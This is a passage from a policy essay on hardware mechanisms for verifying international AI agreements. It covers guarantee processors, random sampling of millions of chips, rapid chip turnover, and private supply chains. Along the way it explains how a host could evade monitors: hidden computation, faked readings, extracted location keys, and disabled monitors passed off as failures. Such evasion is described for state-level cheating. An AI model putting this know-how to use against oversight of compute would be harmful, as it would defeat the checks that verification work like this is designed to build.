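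The flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) proposal aims to check the computation itself. It places the accelerator in a secure enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. In the version Petrie and Aarne favour, everything going in or out of the accelerator passes through an interlock, a gate that the guarantee processor can monitor and control. The guarantee processor checks whether the work follows the agreed rules and signs a statement if it does. The inspector sees the statement but not the data, much as with an information barrier.

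*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the ideal guarantee processor as open-source and standardised. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues prefer a separate chip because an auditor can examine it more easily than a circuit inside a closed accelerator. But someone could divert accelerators before they are fitted with their guarantee processors. Combining the two in one chip would make diversion and auditing harder.

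Petrie and Aarne offer three ways to gain confidence in the guarantee processor. The first is to publish its design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. The second is to use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Its regular structure may make physical changes easier to see, and users can vary the configuration so that many trojans planted in advance would no longer work. However, *BRACE* reports undisclosed functions in chips of this kind. The third is to buy processors from three different manufacturers, give them the same instructions and accept the majority result. This looks the most promising for rival states, because a saboteur would have to compromise two suppliers to produce a false result.

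The guarantee processor would be small only compared with the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to repeat the work of one of Blackwell's 192 computing units, which takes about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. If transistor count scales with computing power, 1/192 of even an H100 is more than 400 million transistors, about 100,000 times as many as in the 6502.

The guarantee processor also needs a reliable clock, random numbers, encryption, and software that the parties can update as the rules change. VNIITF's designers tried to keep this kind of complexity out of their Trusted Processor. A less capable guarantee processor would be easier to authenticate but could check less of the accelerator's work.

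### What the small part can find out

Even if both sides fully trusted the guarantee processor, it would still need accurate information about an accelerator that the inspector doesn't trust. Petrie and Aarne's method for counting the operations that went into a model shows why that information is hard to get.

Data pass back and forth between chips during training, so a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. Adding the totals gives 5,000, when the right answer is 3,000. Petrie and Aarne therefore have each interlock keep a separate count for every chip, c(s). When data arrive with the sender's counts, c′(s), the interlock keeps the higher figure for each chip:

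c(s) ← max(c(s), c′(s))

The sum over all chips then gives the number of operations that could have contributed to the data.

This is a good way to combine the counts, but it assumes that each interlock has an accurate count for its own accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting this count from the accelerator's performance counters, the code it receives or its power use. The counters are part of the chip, which the inspector doesn't trust. The code shows what the host told the chip to do, which may differ from what the chip did. Power use is harder to falsify but gives only an approximate count.

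The best remedy is to recompute some of the work. The host declares each operation, and the guarantee processor repeats a random selection and compares the results. If a fraction f of the results are false, the chance of finding at least one in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of results are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Nobody needs to understand the inside of the accelerator to do these checks, so the chip's complexity hardly matters for them.

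But recomputing can show only that the declared work is correct, and an accelerator with hidden functions could do that work correctly while also doing undeclared work. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that internal state the guarantee processor can't reach would make its checks difficult. The guarantee processor could read the accelerator's memory directly, but they warn that a sophisticated host might fake the readings if they pass through other components.

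Hidden work takes time and electricity, though, and its results are of no use unless they leave the chip. A power meter and strict accounting for outgoing data would therefore limit how much hidden work a host could do. A treaty could probably tolerate a limit of 1% of a data centre's capacity, but if the limit were 30%, the treaty would have to set its thresholds much lower to compensate.

Nobody can settle this question from the design alone, and the hardware is at an early stage. The prototype that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues described in 2024 used off-the-shelf parts costing less than $5,000 per unit and wasn't meant to meet all the security requirements. Ansari found no published work on how much performance an accelerator would lose if all its traffic had to pass through a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures.

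A warhead detector has an easier task because it measures radiation directly. The host can add shielding or substitute other materials, but plutonium can't behave differently when someone is measuring it, as an AI accelerator running software could.

The precedent therefore fails for any mechanism that relies on an accelerator's own reports, such as the H100's operation counters, because that chip is too complex for any inspector to examine as thoroughly as a 6502. For a separate guarantee processor, complexity weakens the precedent, but the weapons laboratories' design rules and stage-by-stage comparisons still apply directly. However, those laboratories were still looking for reliable ways to authenticate much simpler devices, and Kütt and Glaser left confirming that a given 6502 is genuine to future work.

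## What changes when there are millions of devices to check?

The largest warhead inspection test described so far, Field Test 34, used 72 real and fake weapons, while AI chips number in the tens of millions. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, about half of them from Nvidia. The total was well above that by late 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

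The number in use is less certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the estimate, includes chips that customers have received but not yet installed, doesn't subtract retired chips, and leaves out smaller designers. Most of its 90% ranges span about a factor of two. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog*.

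Checking 20 million chips sounds hopeless next to checking a few dozen warheads, but for one kind of cheating it is easier.

### Why a large stock is easy to sample

An inspector who can't examine every device can pick some at random. The number to examine is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N).

Here N is the number of devices the agreement covers, and M is the number the host would have to alter to commit a serious violation. The inspector chooses p, the chance of examining at least one altered device. n is the number of examinations, and ln is the natural logarithm.

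This is the earlier formula for spot-checking a chip's calculations, solved for n, with M/N replacing f, the fraction of false results.

Suppose a host declares 50 warheads and one is a fake. The inspector sets each warhead aside after examining it, so the chance of having found the fake after n inspections is n/50. A 90% chance takes 45 inspections, almost the whole stock. (The formula would give 114, because it allows the inspector to pick the same warhead twice. In a stock of millions that happens too rarely to matter.)

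If an agreement covers 10 million chips and the host has altered 10,000 of them, inspectors would, by the formula, need to examine about 2,300 chips, or 0.023% of the stock, for the same 90% chance. Examining another 2,300 would raise the chance to 99%.

The chips are easier to check because one chip can't train a large model in any useful time, so the host has to alter many of them. If the host alters M chips, and M is a small part of the stock, the inspector needs to examine a share of about 2.3/M to have a 90% chance of finding at least one, however large the stock is. If a single altered chip mattered as much as a single fake warhead, the inspector would have to examine 9 million chips.

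### Would it cost more than nuclear inspections?

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) uses a version of this formula to estimate the cost of chip inspections. In its scheme, inspectors name a random sample of chips by serial identifier, the data centre's operator gives them access, and the inspectors check each chip for tampering.

Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, out of a stock of 2.5 billion. Inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. Epoch AI counted about 20 million chips at the end of 2025. With that stock and the same assumptions about the violation, inspectors would have to examine 460 to 4,600 chips a year.

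These totals wouldn't change much if the host were in a hurry. It could do the same work in two months with six times as many chips. Inspectors would then need six rounds of checks a year, but each round could be a sixth as large.

He compared the results with the work of the IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear material:

| Measure | IAEA, 2019–2020 | AI chips, on Baker's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
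| Inspections a year | 2,900 | Similar, if each large data centre gets a few visits (he cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 such centres) |
| Items examined a year | 25,000 seals and roughly 140,000 other items | 58,000 to 580,000 chips |
| World output lost to interruptions | 0.002% | 0.006% |

The last row assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day, and that AI chips produce the entire output of the world economy. The second assumption is extremely pessimistic, which makes the low result more convincing. Baker concluded that the direct costs would be lower than the IAEA's or roughly similar, by which he meant less than ten times larger.

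This is a rough calculation from 2023, and some of the inputs are guesses. The figure of 140,000 items, for instance, comes from assuming that inspectors examine 250 items at each of 560 facilities. Still, the general conclusion would hold even with fairly large errors. At the H100's release price of $34,000, 2.5 billion chips would cost $85 trillion, so there are unlikely to be that many soon.

A bigger problem is that the comparison covers the number of items but not the time needed to check each one. An IAEA inspector can check a seal quickly, but no one has a quick and reliable way to examine an accelerator. Baker knew this and listed developing secure, affordable methods for verifying hardware as a precondition. The IAEA also has an easier job than a warhead inspector because it can usually look at its own measurements. Baker's figures therefore suggest that the number of inspections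 would be manageable, but they don't show that the inspections would work.

### Chips sit in buildings

An inspector also has to travel to the chips. Suppose the 10 million chips are spread evenly over 1,000 data centres and the host has put all 10,000 altered ones in a single building. A random sample of 2,300 chips would average 2.3 per building, so the inspector would have to visit about 900 of the 1,000 buildings. As with finding a single altered warhead in a stockpile, the inspector has to check most of the buildings to have a good chance of finding the one with altered chips.

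Nine hundred visits is still less than a third of the number the IAEA makes in a year, but the number of buildings to inspect could grow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that developers may be able to link groups of perhaps 5,000 chips at separate sites into one large training run, so inspectors may need to monitor fairly small data centres. If the 10 million chips sat in 2,000 groups of that size and two groups had been altered, inspectors would need about 1,370 visits for a 90% chance of visiting at least one altered group.

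Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their locations. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so inspectors could get most of their lists of chips from those five companies.

Some chips would deserve more attention than others because they have more computing power. According to Epoch AI, a TPU v4i, an older Google chip, has about 7% of an H100's computing power, while the newer TPU v7 has about 2.3 times as much as an H100. An inspector would do better to select chips with probability proportional to their computing power, because giving every chip the same chance would waste effort on weak ones. M/N then becomes the altered chips' share of total computing power.

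A random sample can only include chips on the inspector's list, and outside estimates are too rough to show that the list is complete. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's stock at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100s), but only to within a factor of ten. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Even the lower figure is 29 times the 10,000 chips in the worked example, so undeclared sites could matter more than anything inspectors find at declared ones.

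### If an examination can miss tampering

The calculation so far assumes that an inspector who picks an altered chip will notice the alteration. That is unrealistic for quick checks, and thorough checks take too long. At the speed assumed earlier for an electron microscope, one microscope would need about 240 years to image just one layer of each of 2,300 chips.

If an examination catches tampering with probability d, M/N in the formula becomes d × M/N. When d is 10%, the sample grows from 2,300 to about 23,000. The inspectors in Field Test 34 caught only 7 of 187 rigged measurements, and at that rate the sample would be about 62,000. An inspectorate on the scale of the IAEA could probably handle samples this large if each check were short.

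This adjustment may be far too optimistic because it treats each examination as an independent 10% chance of detection. Suppose instead that the inspector's method reliably reveals one kind of alteration in ten and never reveals the other nine. A host that picks an alteration at random has a 90% chance of choosing one the inspector can't see, and it can then use that alteration on all 10,000 chips. The inspector's chance of success stays at 10% whether it examines 23,000 chips or all 10 million. A host that knows the inspector's method can deliberately choose an alteration that the method misses.

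Checking more chips lowers the risk of missing a problem by chance, but it doesn't help if the method can't detect the problem, so inspectors would need several methods that fail in different ways. They could check a large sample quickly and take a much smaller sample apart. Laboratory time would limit the smaller sample more than the cost of the destroyed chips would. Even 2,300 H100s would cost about $78 million at the release price, a small expense next to that of large AI projects, which use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

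### How many altered chips would matter?

The sample size depends heavily on M. Choosing M is as much a political judgement as a technical one, because the negotiators have to decide how much secret computation they could tolerate. The table shows the number of examinations needed for a 90% chance when an agreement covers 10 million chips.

| Altered chips that would amount to a serious violation (M) | If every examination works | If each has an independent 10% chance of working |
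|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 230 | 2,300 |
| 10,000 | 2,300 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 230,000 |
| 100 | 230,000 | 2.3 million |

Baker's range for M looks high for some purposes. He cites the training run for Google's language model PaLM, which used about 6,000 chips for two months. That is equivalent to 1,000 chips for a year, a tenth of his lower figure.

M also falls over time if the agreement forbids a fixed level of capability. According to Epoch AI, the performance of individual chips has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to train a given model. Suppose, for illustration, that they halve it every year. After three years, the two trends together would reduce M from 10,000 chips to about 300, and the sample would rise from 2,300 to about 75,000. Baker suggested that an agreement's computation threshold should change as algorithms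 improve. Lowering the threshold keeps the agreement relevant but makes it harder to verify.

An agreement could instead aim to prevent either side from secretly overtaking the best openly developed models. M might then stay high or even grow, because the largest projects keep using more computing power. Baker's range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips would be more reasonable for that purpose.

The hardest case is a ban on running a particular model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's research, says that on paper one Nvidia GB300 can match eight H200s at running models. In a test with one model, the GB300 reached only about half its calculated speed. Even so, a single new chip generation could sharply reduce the number of hidden chips needed to break the ban. If a hundred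 were enough, random sampling would be close to useless for finding them.

### When every chip has the same flaw

Random sampling catches a host that alters only some chips. The inspector can compare chips with one another, and the altered ones will stand out because most of the stock is genuine. But if a saboteur puts a hidden function into the design, every chip will have it. The first chip the inspector picks is certain to be affected, and comparing it with any other chip will show no difference.

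To find such a flaw, the inspector needs a trustworthy design to compare the chip with. The Los Alamos proposal for warhead detectors met this need fairly well, because both states had agreed on the design. An inspector of AI chips would have to get the design from the manufacturer and then understand it, which is hard because accelerators are so complex.

Accidental flaws matter too, because an attacker who finds one can use it on every chip that shares it. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 3.6 million H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2024. By mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Nvidia's Blackwell families accounted for about half of the world's peak AI computing power. One usable flaw common to those chips could undermine monitoring of about half of that computing power. The AVNG may also have had flaws, but anyone who found one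 would have gained control over a single device in Sarov.

A flaw does more damage if attackers can exploit it without physical access to each chip. A location check, for example, relies on a secret key inside the chip, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. If every chip has its own key and each extraction takes a technician one day, 10,000 extractions would take 40 people about a year. A state could manage that, but the work would be hard to hide from cameras, and any of the 40 might reveal it. A software attack would need only a few people to write it, and copying it to 10,000 chips would take almost no extra work. Defences therefore have to be close to perfect against software attacks but may only need to be good against physical ones.

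Attackers can also practise on AI chips. A host's engineers would have had little chance to experiment on a jointly built warhead detector without the other side noticing. But they could buy a hundred AI chips for a few million dollars, break most of them while learning to defeat the protections, and then use the technique on chips under inspection. Export controls don't prevent this, as the smuggling estimates show.

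Inspectors and independent researchers can buy the same chips, though, and may find a flaw first. This is an advantage over warhead detectors, which few outsiders have been able to test. I expect attackers to benefit more, but that depends on whether anyone can fix a flaw in millions of chips once it is found. A software update may be enough for a flaw in firmware, but the circuits of a finished chip can't be changed.

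Using several chip designs would limit the damage from any one flaw. The market already provides some variety, since Nvidia has half of it and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei account for most of the rest. But inspectors would have to study every design, and the host could move its secret work to whichever chip was least secure.

### Innocent anomalies

In the UK–Norway exercises, both teams could stop and discuss a broken seal or an odd reading. With millions of chips, unexplained readings would be routine, because chips fail, technicians replace them, cables come loose, and monitoring devices stop reporting.

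If a quick check catches 10% of altered chips and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones, a sample of 23,000 chips containing about 23 altered ones would produce two or three correct detections and about 230 false alarms. Roughly 99% of alarms would therefore be false. This is tolerable if the inspector can send every flagged chip to a laboratory for a closer look. It is much less tolerable if each alarm leads to a diplomatic complaint, because the inspector would soon lose credibility and the host would have a ready excuse for the real cases.

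The same problem is worse with continuous monitoring. If 1% of the monitors on 10 million chips are out of order at any time, 100,000 chips are unobserved, ten times as many as the host needs for the violation in the worked example. The host could also break some monitors on purpose and report them as ordinary failures. An agreement would have to limit how much computing power could be unmonitored at once, perhaps by requiring operators to switch off any chip whose monitor had failed. That would reduce the host's capacity by 1%, far more than the 0.006% that Baker estimated for inspections.

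The large number of devices helps inspectors when the host has to tamper with thousands of chips separately, but the warhead precedent fails when one flaw affects them all. Inspectors should therefore first take apart a few copies of each widely used design. A random sample of thousands is worth collecting only once they know what an unaltered chip should look like.

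## What happens when the hardware is replaced every year or two?

An inspector who has learned what an unaltered chip looks like can use that knowledge only until the manufacturer changes the design. Warhead inspectors hardly had this problem, because plutonium stays the same for decades.

| Equipment | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVNG | Start of the Trilateral Initiative, 1996 | Demonstration, 2009 | 13 |
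| UK–Norway barrier | Start of joint design, 2007 | Laboratory device, 2015 | 8 |
| Nvidia Hopper | Large-scale sales, 2023 | Large-scale sales of Blackwell, early to mid-2025 | About 2 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Large-scale sales, early to mid-2025 | First Rubin shipments, August 2026 | Just over 1 |
| Nvidia Rubin | First shipments, August 2026 | Next rack design, 2027 or 2028 | 1 to 2 |

The Hopper and Blackwell dates come from Epoch AI, and the Rubin date comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. The last row is less certain because *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) mentions rumours that the next rack has slipped from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia's chief executive didn't address the rumours.

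Politics caused much of the AVNG's delay, so the engineering itself doesn't have to take thirteen years. But even the Trilateral group's 18-month estimate for building and reviewing a system is about as long as the time between Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chip generations.

Huawei releases chips on its own schedule, so inspectors under a US–China agreement would have to keep up with both its releases and Nvidia's. The American think tank IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) names the Ascend 910C as China's best chip in December 2025 and says Huawei's three-year roadmap had nothing to match Nvidia's H200, a 2024 chip, before the last quarter of 2027.

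### From an agreement to most of the world's chips

The usual estimate of how long chip mechanisms would take comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne and colleagues for CNAS, a Washington think tank. They expected leading chip companies to need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. Ansari cites them as estimating that it would take another four years for enough of the chips in use to have it.

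Suppose two states sign an agreement in January 2027 and the chip companies start work immediately.

| | If development takes 18 months | If development takes 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| First chips with the mechanism | July 2028 | January 2031 |
| Widespread use, four years later | July 2032 | January 2035 |
| New generations by then, at one a year | 5 | 8 |
| New generations by then, at one every two years | 2 | 4 |

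IFP finds that Nvidia has moved from a new generation every two or three years to roughly one a year, so the higher counts look more likely.

The development estimates may be too short for an agreement between rivals. *Can hardware save us from software*, a forecasting essay, reads the CNAS report as allowing four to eight years to develop chips that can withstand attacks by states, and tentatively subtracts about a year for progress since 2024. Chip companies also have to finish the mechanism before they settle a generation's design, or it has to wait for the next generation.

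The four years for deployment, on the other hand, could be too long, because new chips quickly overtake old ones. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) puts growth in the world's AI computing power at 3.3-fold a year. If every new chip carried the mechanism and nobody retired any old chips, the share of computing power without it after t years would be

s = 1 / 3.3ᵗ.

That is half after seven months, 9% after two years and less than 1% after four.

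But this assumes that all manufacturers switch on the same day and that customers keep buying at the same rate. An agreement to limit AI development might well reduce purchases, so old chips would matter for longer. If the world's stock stopped growing and owners replaced each chip after six years, half of the stock would still lack the mechanism after three years.

Ansari adds another reason to move quickly. A few manufacturers currently make nearly all advanced chips, so a small number of governments could require the mechanism. That concentration may not last much longer than it would take to develop and deploy the mechanism.

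### Why approval doesn't carry over

An inspector's approval applies to particular hardware running particular firmware, but part of it sometimes carries over to a new product. The H100 and H200 contain the same main processor, according to IFP, but the H200 has six stacks of newer memory instead of five. An inspector with good images of the H100's processor could reuse them and concentrate on the memory and its connections.

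A new generation leaves much less to reuse. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* lists a new accelerator, a new general-purpose processor, new memory and new networking chips. Each change undoes a different part of the inspector's work:

- With a new layout, the old reference images no longer match the chip. The inspector also has to trace the data paths again, in case one of them now bypasses the security circuits.
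- New circuits need new firmware, so the inspector has to repeat the search for hidden functions in the code.
- New packaging changes where power, cooling and data enter. A tamper-evident enclosure has to fit around all of these, and each opening is a possible way in.

An inspector who had learned how much power an H100 draws during training would also have to start again with Rubin.

Manufacturers are unlikely to wait for all this. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, a Korean news report (박, 2026), notes that Nvidia needed only a month to go from producing the first Rubin rack to supplying customers. By December 2026 it was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, or about 72,000 accelerators if each rack holds 72. At that rate, Nvidia would ship about 1.3 million accelerators during an 18-month review.

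The host would then have to leave the new chips idle or run them without approval. Idle chips would be very expensive, since Nvidia's first quarter of Rubin shipments brought in nearly $20 billion, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Inspectors could start while engineers are still designing the chip, but the manufacturer would then have to show an unreleased product to a rival state.

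### Who approves an update?

The firmware would probably change even if the hardware didn't. After an update, even a small bug fix, the firmware no longer matches the approved copy, so the host in effect has a different device until someone reviews the new version.

If the manufacturer alone can sign updates, it can add a hidden switch after the inspection. If both sides have to sign, either can block a repair, and the inspector's government might prefer to leave a flaw in place so that its intelligence services can exploit it. Asking the inspector to review a repair also reveals the flaw to a rival before any chip has been fixed.

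Forbidding updates would avoid these problems, but the device would then keep its flaws for life. This is a serious drawback because security hardware is often flawed. Ansari cites Intel's SGX, a feature that isolates sensitive programs from the rest of a computer, in which researchers have repeatedly found new weaknesses. Cryptography built permanently into a chip is a particular concern, because if someone breaks the method, the owner has to replace the hardware.

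CNAS proposes compulsory updates, enforced by a security module on each chip that would stop the chip from working unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware. This is a good way to fix flaws quickly in exported chips, where the exporting country sets the rules. It is much less attractive between rivals, because whoever issues the updates could change what every chip reports.

Updates would also happen routinely, not just in emergencies. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early description of the guarantee processor, calls for a device whose rules decision-makers can change "without retooling the hardware". An agreement would need this flexibility to lower its computation thresholds over time. But the same flexibility also makes it possible to add hidden functions to the processor.

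The best compromise is probably to make only a small part of the device permanent. That part would check that both sides had signed an update and refuse any older version, so that the host couldn't reinstall one with a known flaw. For urgent repairs, the host could install the update first and let the inspector review it afterwards, with extra physical checks in the meantime. This works only if each review finishes before the next urgent update. If urgent updates came every three months and reviews took as long, the inspector would never have a fully approved device.

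The warhead laboratories have little experience to offer here, because the AVNG's task never changed.

### What could stay the same

Chip designers could keep one small security module unchanged across generations, so an inspector would need to understand its logic only once. CNAS proposes putting such a module on every high-performance data-centre chip. If two generations use the same manufacturing process, as Hopper and Blackwell do, designers might even be able to copy its physical layout. But the module's connections to the rest of the chip would still change, and the inspector would have to check them again.

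A module in a separate chip would be easier to keep identical. The two sides could manufacture several years' supply in one batch and store it under joint guard. Such a module would suit jobs that involve little data, such as checking licences or signing location reports. It would be a poor choice for monitoring everything that enters and leaves an accelerator, because the traffic keeps getting faster. NVIDIA (2026) advertises networking processors for Rubin that handle up to 800 gigabits per second. A monitor designed for slower chips would either slow the accelerator or miss some of its traffic.

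Another option is to certify an interface instead of a chip. The agreement would specify which queries a chip must respond to and in what format, and each manufacturer could decide how to implement this. This would help with the variety of chip designs, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an open challenge. However, a chip could still return false information in the correct format.

An interface is therefore most useful when the inspector can check its answers from outside the chip. In a location check, the speed of light sets the same limit on distance for every chip generation, so the inspector only has to re-examine how each new chip protects its key. An inspector can also check declared work from outside by recomputing a sample of it, but can't check an operation counter's reading this way.

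The third option is to attach monitoring hardware to existing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then retrofit it. *Can hardware save us from software* estimates that retrofitting would take two to four years. After an agreement in January 2027, the work would finish between about the end of 2030 and the end of 2032, which could be more than a year ahead of the faster schedule for built-in mechanisms.

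Retrofitting has weaknesses too. According to the essay, hardware added after manufacture is more vulnerable than hardware designed in from the start. Newer racks may also leave less room for additions. Rubin's trays have no internal cables, and market rumours were that Nvidia planned to deliver them fully assembled. An inspector might have to ask Nvidia to leave space for the monitor.

Still, a big advantage of separate hardware is that its designers don't have to follow the chip makers' release dates. They can keep a monitor in service for ten years if it is fast enough, and inspectors can spend those years looking for its flaws. Physical inspections could cover some of the wait, since inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras almost immediately.

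Rapid replacement means the warhead precedent fails for approving whole accelerators, because the next generation is likely to arrive before the inspector has finished with the current one. It only weakens the precedent for separate monitors and small modules, because both sides can agree on a design and keep it.

### Old chips lose value, but they still work

Fast replacement also has a benefit, because a host that hides old chips without the mechanism falls further behind every year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. Even if OpenAI had kept every chip from 2023, they would have supplied only about 6% of its computing power two years later. Gil Luria, a financial analyst quoted in SpaceDaily, warned that chips lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three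 to four years.

The market hasn't followed that prediction so far. In November 2026, Observer reported that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips were paying up to twice the original rate. Nvidia also shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended in October. Limited supply is part of the reason. CNAS (2026) explains that manufacturers are reluctant to add factories because new ones are expensive, slow to build and risky if demand falls.

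Old chips also remain useful for the work that would matter most under an agreement. IFP found that companies had kept using each recent generation to train leading models for about four years on average. It estimated that a training cluster built from H200s would cost only about 50% more than an equally powerful one built from Blackwell chips. Researchers keep using even older hardware. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 15,327 citations of the A100, Hopper's predecessor, in research papers, compared with 9,823 for the H100 and H200.

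As with sample sizes, the threat from old chips depends on the agreement's purpose. It shrinks over time if the aim is to prevent one party from secretly overtaking another, but grows if the agreement bans a fixed level of capability. Chips wear out, but a host could keep some in storage.

Falling prices could even make cheating easier. Buying 10,000 H100s at their release price would cost $340 million. If Luria's prediction eventually came true, a secret project could buy them for $34 million to $51 million.

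Old chips can also shrink to a tiny share of all computing power and still be numerous enough to be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. A host that kept 1% of that would have 160,000 H100-equivalents, 16 times the violation in the earlier sampling example. An agreement would therefore have to track old chips until their owners destroyed them, even after most companies had stopped wanting them.

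## What changes when private companies design, make and own the hardware?

Most of the owners who would have to account for old chips are companies. Companies also designed and built nearly all of those chips, whereas state laboratories built the warhead detectors. A government can legally compel only the companies within its reach, and no single government controls all the firms that contribute to an AI chip.

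### From the designer to the tenant

The example in the table is an Nvidia accelerator that ends up in an American data centre, where an AI developer rents it. The names are the main suppliers or typical examples.

| Step | How someone there could alter the chip | Whose secrets an inspection there would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Designer (Nvidia) | Add a hidden function to every copy, or sign firmware that contains one | Nvidia's circuit designs and source code |
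| Design-tool suppliers (Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens) | Make the software change circuits while it turns a design into a layout | The suppliers' source code |
| Component suppliers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for memory) | Hide a function in a memory stack or another part | The suppliers' designs and production methods |
| Foundry (TSMC, in Taiwan) | Change the masks, the patterns used to print the chip | TSMC's manufacturing process and its other customers' designs |
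| Server assembler (Foxconn, Supermicro) | Swap parts, add a component to a board or load different firmware | Board designs, prices and customer orders |
| Data centre owner (Microsoft, CoreWeave) | Open servers, rewire them or disconnect monitors | Building layouts, security arrangements and customers' usage |
| Tenant (OpenAI) | Change the software; change the hardware only if the owner allows access | Model weights, code and user data |

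Anyone from the designer to the foundry could put a hardware trojan into an entire product line, whereas the assembler and the data centre owner can alter only the machines they handle. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, so its factories would be an efficient place both to monitor production and to cheat. The Board thinks rivals would need joint audits to gain confidence that hardware and software contain no backdoors. It also warns that someone could tamper with chips before they reach a secure enclosure.

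Custody of hardware on its way to the data centre is already a concern. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro over exports of Nvidia chips to China, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The charge is about smuggling rather than tampering, but anyone who could divert a rack of servers would also have time to alter it.

The trade secrets in an AI accelerator are harder to deal with than the secrets in a warhead because they belong to companies in several countries. One government owns all the secrets in a warhead, so it can weigh the risk of revealing some of them against the value of a treaty. The US government can't agree to reveal TSMC's secrets on the company's behalf, and TSMC might see little benefit to itself in the agreement.

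A state that can buy or smuggle a chip can already take it apart, so letting inspectors image a finished chip would reveal little more. Design files and TSMC's process settings are much more sensitive, but the design files are also the best evidence for authentication.

Private ownership also splits the host's role among a state that signs the agreement, a company that runs the data center, and a tenant company that decides what the chips compute. The tenant could break the agreement without the state knowing, which is hard to imagine with a warhead. It could also rent chips in another country, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists as a way around mechanisms that depend on location.

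### Whose chip, in whose data centre?

Suppose that the United States and China inspect each other's data centres.

| Chip and location | Harder problem | For whom | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-designed chip in the United States | Authentication | China, as inspector | An American firm designed the chip and the American host controls it |
| US-designed chip in China | Certification | China, as host | The chip might leak data, or Washington might be able to shut it down |
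| Chinese-designed chip in the United States | Certification | United States, as host | The chip might leak data, or Beijing might be able to shut it down |
| Chinese-designed chip in China | Authentication | United States, as inspector | A Chinese firm designed the chip and the Chinese host controls it |

Warhead verification also raised the question of who supplies the detector, and the weapons laboratories proposed designing it jointly. Chip companies have no commercial reason to design a whole accelerator with a rival state, but the two states could still jointly design a small, separate monitor.

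Detecting alterations to an American chip in China would be easier, but still difficult. US inspectors could ask Nvidia what an unaltered copy looks like, but the Chinese host would still have the chip to itself between visits.

Large American data centres use few if any Chinese accelerators, so the work of certifying a rival's chips falls almost entirely on China. This undermines one reason warhead inspections seemed fair, which was that each side would both inspect and be inspected.

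American policy may restore the balance between American and Chinese inspectors by separating the two countries' chip markets. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling its H200 chips to China under licence. A pending bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would also block sales of chips as advanced as Blackwell for at least 18 months. If China then relies on its own chips, each country's inspectors will have to authenticate chips that the host's own industry designed.

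Data centres in other countries don't fit neatly into the table. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Chinese companies have rented computing power in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and that on 17 November 2026 the US Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to such countries. Inspecting such a site would involve an American chip, a local owner and a Chinese tenant, and would require the local government's agreement.

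### The dispute over the H20

China raised the certification problem publicly in 2025. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over concerns that others could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). The H20 is a less powerful version of Nvidia's Hopper chips, made for China to comply with US export rules. Washington had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks before the summons.

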